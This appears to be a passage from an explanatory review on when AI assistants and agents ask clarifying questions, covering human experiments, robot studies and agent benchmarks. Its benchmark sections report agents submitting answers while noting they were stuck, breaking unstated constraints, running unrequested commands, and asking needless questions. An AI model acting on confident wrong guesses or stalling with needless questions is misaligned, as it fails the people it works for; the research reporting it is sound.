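In the first of two experiments, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks are available. They could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu was short (two drinks of each kind) or long (four of each), and the customer's preference was either unclear or almost certain.

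With a long menu, people asked more often when the preference was unclear, but with a short menu, uncertainty made no reliable difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything more often. To see why under the model, suppose the ideal short answer is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind of drink is worth 0, and a full list is worth somewhat less than 1 because it is tedious. The next table shows the formula's results for the average fitted values.

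| Menu | Customer's preference | Regret of the best answer | Predicted rate of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Almost certain | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Unclear | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Almost certain | 0.11 | 44% |

When the full list is short, a bartender can play it safe by reciting it with little effort, and so has little reason to ask. Versions of the model that ignored either effort or uncertainty fitted the answers worse.

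The second experiment used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In the high-stakes version of such a task, a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The 118 participants in the analysis rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action. Some uncertainty raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points and lowered those for acting straight away by 26. More uncertainty lowered the ratings for acting by another 8 points but did not raise those for asking any further. Making the mistake more serious raised the ratings for asking by only 4.5 points.

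People therefore seem to respond to the stakes in the direction the theory predicts, though less strongly than the building example would suggest. The participants chose among written options in imagined scenes, so their choices had no real consequences. Tsvilodub and colleagues also didn't vary the downsides of asking, which can include delay and looking incompetent in front of a superior.

For machines, some evidence suggests that directly estimating the benefit of intervening works better than measuring uncertainty alone. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compared ways to decide when to redirect a language-model agent. A learned estimate of the benefit of redirecting beat thresholds on confidence, entropy and similar signals in 11 of 12 settings.

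**Calibrated sets.** An assistant's probabilities may not match how often it is right. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, correct for this with *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options the assistant should keep open. Their robot arm works as follows:

1. A control program proposes ten ways to carry out the next step. A second program predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words.
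2. The robot merges identical outcomes and adds "none of the above". A vision-language model then gives each option a probability of being what the person asked for.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff.
4. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person which they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls, and learns from what they do.

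The researchers set the cutoff using 80 earlier examples, half of them with ambiguous instructions. For each example, they noted the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. They then chose a cutoff low enough that, in new cases of the same kind, the robot would keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time.

Suppose the cutoff at the building table is 0.15. After the person places one block beside the first, the wall (0.76) and the staircase (0.17) both remain candidates, so the assistant asks. After the person places a second block beside the first, only the wall (0.88) remains, so the assistant acts.

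In one task, the arm put a cup into one of two bins. An existing system that followed the model's raw choice raised success over the unguided arm by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

People also intervened less, during 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the control program triggered a request for help. This measure favors asking questions, because each question counts as one step no matter how long it takes to answer.

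This system assigns probabilities to outcomes rather than goals, so it avoids the problem with entropy in the wall and staircase example. If a block beside the last one suits both structures, that outcome gets a probability of 0.98 and the robot goes ahead. But the rule doesn't account for the size of the loss. With a belief of 0.88 in a wall, the assistant at the building table would act whether it was placing the block loose or gluing it, even though gluing has an expected value of −3.2. A designer can set the threshold above 85% for risky steps, but choosing the right threshold requires $G$, $L$ and $c$.

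### Choosing the question

A good question divides the likely goals. If the person answers truthfully, the information gained from a yes-or-no question equals the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. After the person places a block beside the first, asking "Is it a wall?" gives the assistant 0.79 bits, while asking "Is it a tower?" gives only 0.34 bits because the assistant already expects a no.

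Ghose and colleagues also choose questions by how much they should reduce entropy, but for simplicity they treat all the answers as equally likely. In this example, the tower question would score 0.64 bits and the wall question 0.57, so the assistant would ask the tower question, which is the worse one. The simplification does little harm when the answers are about equally likely. In one of three trials with a real robot, someone who wanted "something healthy" had fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer, "the bowl", suggested a salad.

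The person also has to be able to answer the question. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell those two speeds apart.

A popular way of choosing questions, called *volume removal*, runs into exactly this trouble. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical options get the highest possible score under it. They recommend information gain instead, which they write as

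$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $q$ is the answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty, given what they want. If the options are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the person would be sure of their answer whatever they wanted, but the robot can't predict it, the gain is a full bit.

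They tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule: the robot stops asking once the burden of even the best question outweighs the information it brings. They prove that this is optimal, because later questions can't be expected to bring more information than the best one available now. The proof applies when value is measured by information. If the designer measured value by better decisions instead, the same rule could stop too early, because two observations can be valuable together even when the first has no value by itself, as in the example with two blocks on top.

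Questions can also target whatever the person's actions left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee. The teacher keeps the mug well away from the laptop but gives little thought to how close it gets to a person. An ordinary learner treats both distances as deliberate, so it forms a misleading belief about distance to people and uses its first questions to correct it.

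One method first sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps the learned belief about the well-taught features, discards the belief about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect. The robot then chooses questions by information gain as usual, and most of them concern the neglected features because those are now the most uncertain.

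The reset can affect which question the assistant asks. Suppose the person's first few blocks were all red, and the assistant is 97% sure that they want red blocks. Asking about colour would provide only 0.19 bits of information, so it asks about something else. If it notices that the person took whichever block was nearest and resets its belief to 50%, the same question is worth 1 bit.

In simulations, the learned behaviour earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the person had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, the reset improved learning. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about also improved learning and made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features in that study.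 When the simulated robot wrongly listed a well-taught feature, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but then performance declined. People who attend only to the distance from a person reveal nothing about how they would trade that distance off against distance from the laptop.

### Why a confidently wrong assistant doesn't ask

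The value of information depends on the assistant's own belief, so a flawed belief also distorts the decision whether to ask. For the person who began a tower with a wide base, the table shows how much the assistant would value a question before subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking it.

| Assistant's human model | Blocks in the base | Belief in a wall | Loose block | Glued block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
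| Tower builders stack from the start | 4 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Tower builders stack from the start | 8 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Some towers have a wide base | 4 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 10 |

With the flawed model, the assistant stops asking about loose blocks after four moves and about glued ones after eight. Yet a question would have saved it 16 with a loose block and 110 with a glued one. The person's moves make the assistant more certain, so it stops asking, even though a question would be the quickest way to find out that it is wrong.

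A missing goal has the same effect. In the arch example, the assistant's belief in a tower was 0.97, so a question about a loose block seemed worth only 0.48. Adding "something else" to the list lowered the belief to 0.70 and raised the question's worth to 4.8. The answers offered also matter, because someone building an arch can't usefully answer "wall, tower or staircase?"

Yuan and colleagues found a similar problem in their robot. In one example, someone asked it to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed plans used the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the vision-language model also strongly favoured that hole. When the researchers first had the model list what the person might mean, its list included the possibility that the person was left-handed, and it gave some probability to "none of the above". Only asking the model to reason step by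 step often made the robot too cautious, so that it asked for clarification in nearly every case.

Checking the model against past cases helps only if new cases resemble them. If nobody in the 80 examples builds towers on a wide base, the cutoff won't account for people who do.

Conflicting evidence about a person's goal can be a useful warning. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. One learning method infers her goal from her words and another from her choices. Both give confident answers, but they conflict, so at least one must be wrong. The researchers suggest falling back on a broader belief about what she wants in such cases, which gives the assistant a reason to ask. But if both methods make the same mistake, the belief stays narrow and the assistant has no reason to check.

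A cruder safeguard is to limit how confident the assistant can be, as Fu and colleagues do with their cap of 0.95. With that cap, a question about a loose block is worth at least 0.8, so the assistant can still skip it. A question about a glued block is worth at least 5.5, so the assistant always asks before using glue. Each extra question carries a penalty of 1 and avoids a loss of 110 if the belief was wrong, so the extra questions are worthwhile if more than 1 in 110 of the assistant's confident guesses are wrong.

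## How well language-model agents know when to ask

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, querying a database or sending email. The assistant at the building table keeps a list of goals with a probability for each, so a designer can calculate the value of asking a question. A language-model agent usually has no such list. The goals it considers are whatever interpretations of the request the model could come up with, and a designer can infer its beliefs only from what it does next. Some systems, such as MindZero, make the model write down its guesses, but ordinary coding agents don't.

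The usual training also gives a model little reason to ask. At the building table, after one block has been placed beside the first, acting on the best guess is worth 6.2 and asking is worth 9. The 9 includes the block that the assistant places after getting the answer, so if training scores each reply by itself, asking is worth −1. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that rewarding finished tasks and human approval in training doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

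### What agents do when details are missing

Trinh and colleagues took tasks from two benchmarks, one for repairing code and one for writing database queries, and had people remove three to five details from each task or make them vague. One database task, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague. If a question was about a missing detail, the colleague supplied it, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Without asking, models passed almost none of these tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts.

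| Model | Task | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Databases | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
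| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | Code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Code | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The problem looks somewhat worse when measured by pass rates than by the questions agents ask, because an agent needs every missing detail to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four details, it finds all four only 14% of the time.

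The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed and wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. They also varied the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing.

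When the request was complete, agents finished the task within its constraints in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, they did so in 12.5%. When a constraint was missing, they still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but every finished run broke the unstated constraint. A request that lacks a constraint still looks complete, unlike one that lacks a goal, so nothing prompts the agent to ask.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. Those gains imply that agents asked questions in roughly a third of the missing-goal runs and one in twenty of the missing-constraint runs.

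How often agents asked depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A rate reported for a model therefore depends partly on the harness used to test it.

Even so, models can differ a lot under the same conditions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three older models through 100 sessions each of underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

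### How much an answer helps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much real exchanges help instead of estimating it. They built 100 software tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least \$4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It then writes the software without further help, and passes only if every acceptance test succeeds.

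GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no chance to ask, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap between no chance to ask and complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate after asking of the nine models tested, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions.

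In these results, the agent had been instructed to clear up critical details and could ask an unlimited number of questions. *ClarEval* (2026), another test for coding agents, also instructs them to ask when a task is ambiguous. Such tests measure how good the questions are, but not whether the agent would have asked without being told to.

Agents also sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements after the conversation. Of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong.

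### Doubt about the request and doubt about the next step

An agent can be unsure because the request is vague or because the work is hard, and asking the user what they want helps only if the request is vague. An agent told to "add a block" may need to ask where, but one told to "put a block on the tower" already knows where, even if it is unsure the tower will hold the block. A single confidence score doesn't separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

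Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates them with a prompt and no training. At every step, the model does the following:

1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. Zero means the request settles everything, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing.
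3. It chooses an action. If the rating is 0.5 or more, the action has to be a question.
4. It rates its confidence in the action.

The ratings and explanations stay in the agent's history, so later steps can draw on them.

Matsnev tested how well agents know when to ask in a simulated shop and a simulated household. Half of the tasks had details removed, such as "put a mug somewhere", and an agent that asked a question on one of these received the full request. The five models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Huang and colleagues already use successors to the first three in their tests.

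The main measure was *F1*, which combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that fell on incomplete tasks, with recall $R$, the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average F1 was 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household, clearly better than the weak baseline of prompting for a single confidence score, which got 0.18 and 0.39. An agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the shop result and about the same as the household result.

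With the extra ratings, the agents' average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% across these two test sets and three ordinary ones. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and gave little thought to the action.

### Asking the user or looking it up

Agents can often find missing information without asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service sessions by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of cases it was in a database, a policy or some other source the agent could check, and in the other 10.9% only the user had it. For example, if an airline customer wants a "later" flight, the agent has to ask how much later, but it should look up the ticket number itself.

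Their method decides between asking, checking and acting:

1. A language model reads the conversation and makes five separate guesses at the user's goal.
2. For each guess $k$, it estimates the probabilities $p_k$ of the possible next actions. Their average is $\bar p$.
3. If the guesses call for different actions, the agent asks the user.
4. If they agree but the right action is still unclear, the agent checks the facts with tools that change nothing.
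5. Otherwise it acts.

With entropy $H$ as the measure of uncertainty, the quantities in steps 3 and 4 are

$$U_{\text{user}} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k), \qquad U_{\text{world}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k)$$

and the agent compares them with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.20.

At the building table, suppose four of the assistant's five guesses are that the person is building a wall, which needs a block beside the last one, and the fifth is a tower, which needs a block on top. Each guess makes the next move certain, so $U_{\text{world}}$ is zero. Averaging the guesses gives the two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.50 in natural logarithms, all of it from $U_{\text{user}}$, so the assistant asks. Now suppose all five guesses are a wall, but the assistant doesn't know whether the box holds any more blocks, and gives "take one from the box" and "fetch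 more" even odds. $U_{\text{user}}$ is then zero and $U_{\text{world}}$ is 0.69, so the assistant looks in the box. $U_{\text{user}}$ is also zero if all five guesses are the same wrong structure, so the assistant has no reason to ask.

With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, the method raised average success on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from 17.4% to 28.2% and cut the average session from 28.9 steps to 21.3. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only check facts reached 22.9%. This ranking is uncertain because the version that only checked facts was slightly ahead on the airline tasks, where a single task changes the success rate by two percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the full method raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%.

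### A question as a step in the plan

In classical planning, every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) treats a question as an action of this kind. Deleting a calendar event has the precondition that the system knows which event the user means, and a question can have that knowledge as its effect. At the building table, using glue could require the system to have confirmed which structure the person wants, and only a question could confirm it.

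The system first lists candidate goals and assigns each a probability. It treats the request as unclear if the leading goal has a low probability, if the second most likely goal is almost as probable, or if a required detail is missing. The agent can then only ask a question. Once the goal is clear, the system offers the agent only the next tool it needs. A stricter variant requires more confidence before offering tools that send, share or delete something, to account for the harm a mistake could do.

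Suresh Babu and Shukla tested seven models on 120 office-style requests, such as "take care of this email". A version that always pursued its best guess carried out the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the version that could ask. For ambiguous requests, the rates were 46.8% and 2.1%.

The system asked a needless question in 16.8% of the runs with a clear request. It succeeded in 94.6% of those runs, compared with 98.9% for simply picking the goal whose description best matched the request.

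The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, had little room to improve. It succeeded in 97.5% of runs with every tool visible and no such system, and in all runs with the system. The weaker Nova 2 Lite's success rate rose from 26% to 89%. The tools were mock-ups and the candidate goals were fixed in advance, so the test didn't include a user whose goal was not on the list.

### What deployed coding agents do

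Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

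Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clear up a vague or incomplete request. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and it also stopped to request passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It interprets the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asked at random, with the same small chance at every decision, would also ask more often on complex tasks, because they involve more decisions per turn.

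Agents also make many decisions without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made the rest. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent. Users were probably happy to leave many of the decisions to the agent, but the figures don't measure how many of the agent's decisions they would have made differently.

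An agent can learn a user's goal without asking, by watching what the user does next. In one real session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A developer who rewrites a function the agent has just written also gives evidence of what they want. The tests by Trinh and colleagues and by Li, Wang and colleagues leave out such evidence, because the agent can learn only from the request, the files and the answers to its questions.

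### Training with a simulated user

If the reward covers the whole task, a question can make up for the reward lost by asking it. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way. The model received 0.3 for each question that asked about a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of missing details it had found.

If only the rewards for single questions count, asking has a positive expected reward when the chance $p$ of hitting a gap satisfies $0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 25\%$. In a task with four gaps, the final reward adds 0.25 for each one found, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%.

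After training on 120 tasks, the model found more of the gaps in 30 new tasks, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also helped with code tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the model learned something general. But it may partly have learned to expect gaps, because every training task had at least three.

Li, Zhang and colleagues reward a question for what its answer reveals. Their formula compares how probable the model finds the user's true goal $\theta^*$ before and after the exchange:

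$$\log P(\theta^* \mid \text{history, question, answer}) - \log P(\theta^* \mid \text{history})$$

At the building table, an answer that raises the probability of a wall from 0.76 to 0.99 would score 0.26. When the agent checks facts instead, the score uses the probability of the correct next action rather than that of the goal. Training a very small model to write the questions raised the Qwen3-8B agent's success rate from 22.5% to 28.2%, almost as high as when the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them untrained. With a stronger agent, the success rate was only slightly higher when the trained model wrote the questions (48.2%) than when an untrained Qwen3-8B did (46.9%).

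One objection is that simulated users are too easy to deal with, partly because they don't get tired of questions. The simulated colleague in the work by Trinh and colleagues returns the exact missing value every time. In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, a second program checks the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees them.

An agent that practises with a cooperative role-player in place of a real user may learn to ask too many questions, because real people sometimes answer wrongly, which makes asking less useful. In the study by Suh and colleagues, this kind of training did not improve the agent's performance with real people.

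Simulated users can also be too strict. They reply that a vague question is irrelevant, whereas a colleague will often guess what the asker needs to know and volunteer it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by basing them on recorded coding sessions. Its user study also checks when people correct, interrupt or redirect an agent, none of which a simulator can do if it only answers questions.

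### Telling judgement from a habit of asking

A test that contains only incomplete requests can't distinguish an agent with good judgement from one that always asks. It also needs complete requests, and it should report separately how often the agent asks about each kind. The next table gives both rates for some of Matsnev's results, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Agent | Setting | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing | F1 |
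|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Household | 93% | 66% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | Household | 48% | 3% | 0.64 |
| GLM-4.7 | Shop | 83% | 39% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | Shop | 11% | 26% | 0.15 |
| One that always asks | Either | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

In the household, DeepSeek had the higher F1, but GPT-5.1 was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked more often when nothing was missing, so its skill in the household didn't extend to the shop.

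Which agent is more useful depends on what share of requests are incomplete. Suppose a question on an incomplete request is worth 3.84, as at the building table with a belief of 0.76, and every question carries a penalty of 1. If half of requests are incomplete, DeepSeek's questions in the household gain 2.0 per incomplete request and GPT-5.1's gain 1.3. If only one in ten is incomplete, GPT-5.1's questions still gain 1.1 per incomplete request, while DeepSeek's lose 3.3. Half of Matsnev's tasks were incomplete, and so was every task in the test by Trinh and colleagues, so both tests may favor agents that ask often more than everyday use would.

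An agent should also be more willing to ask when a wrong guess would be more serious. The results of the tests described here are broken down by what information is missing, but not by how serious a wrong guess would be. A better test would pair tasks that lack the same information but have different consequences, such as a request to open a file and a request to delete one, each with an unclear file name. Tsvilodub and colleagues made this kind of comparison with people, who were only slightly more willing to ask when the stakes were higher.
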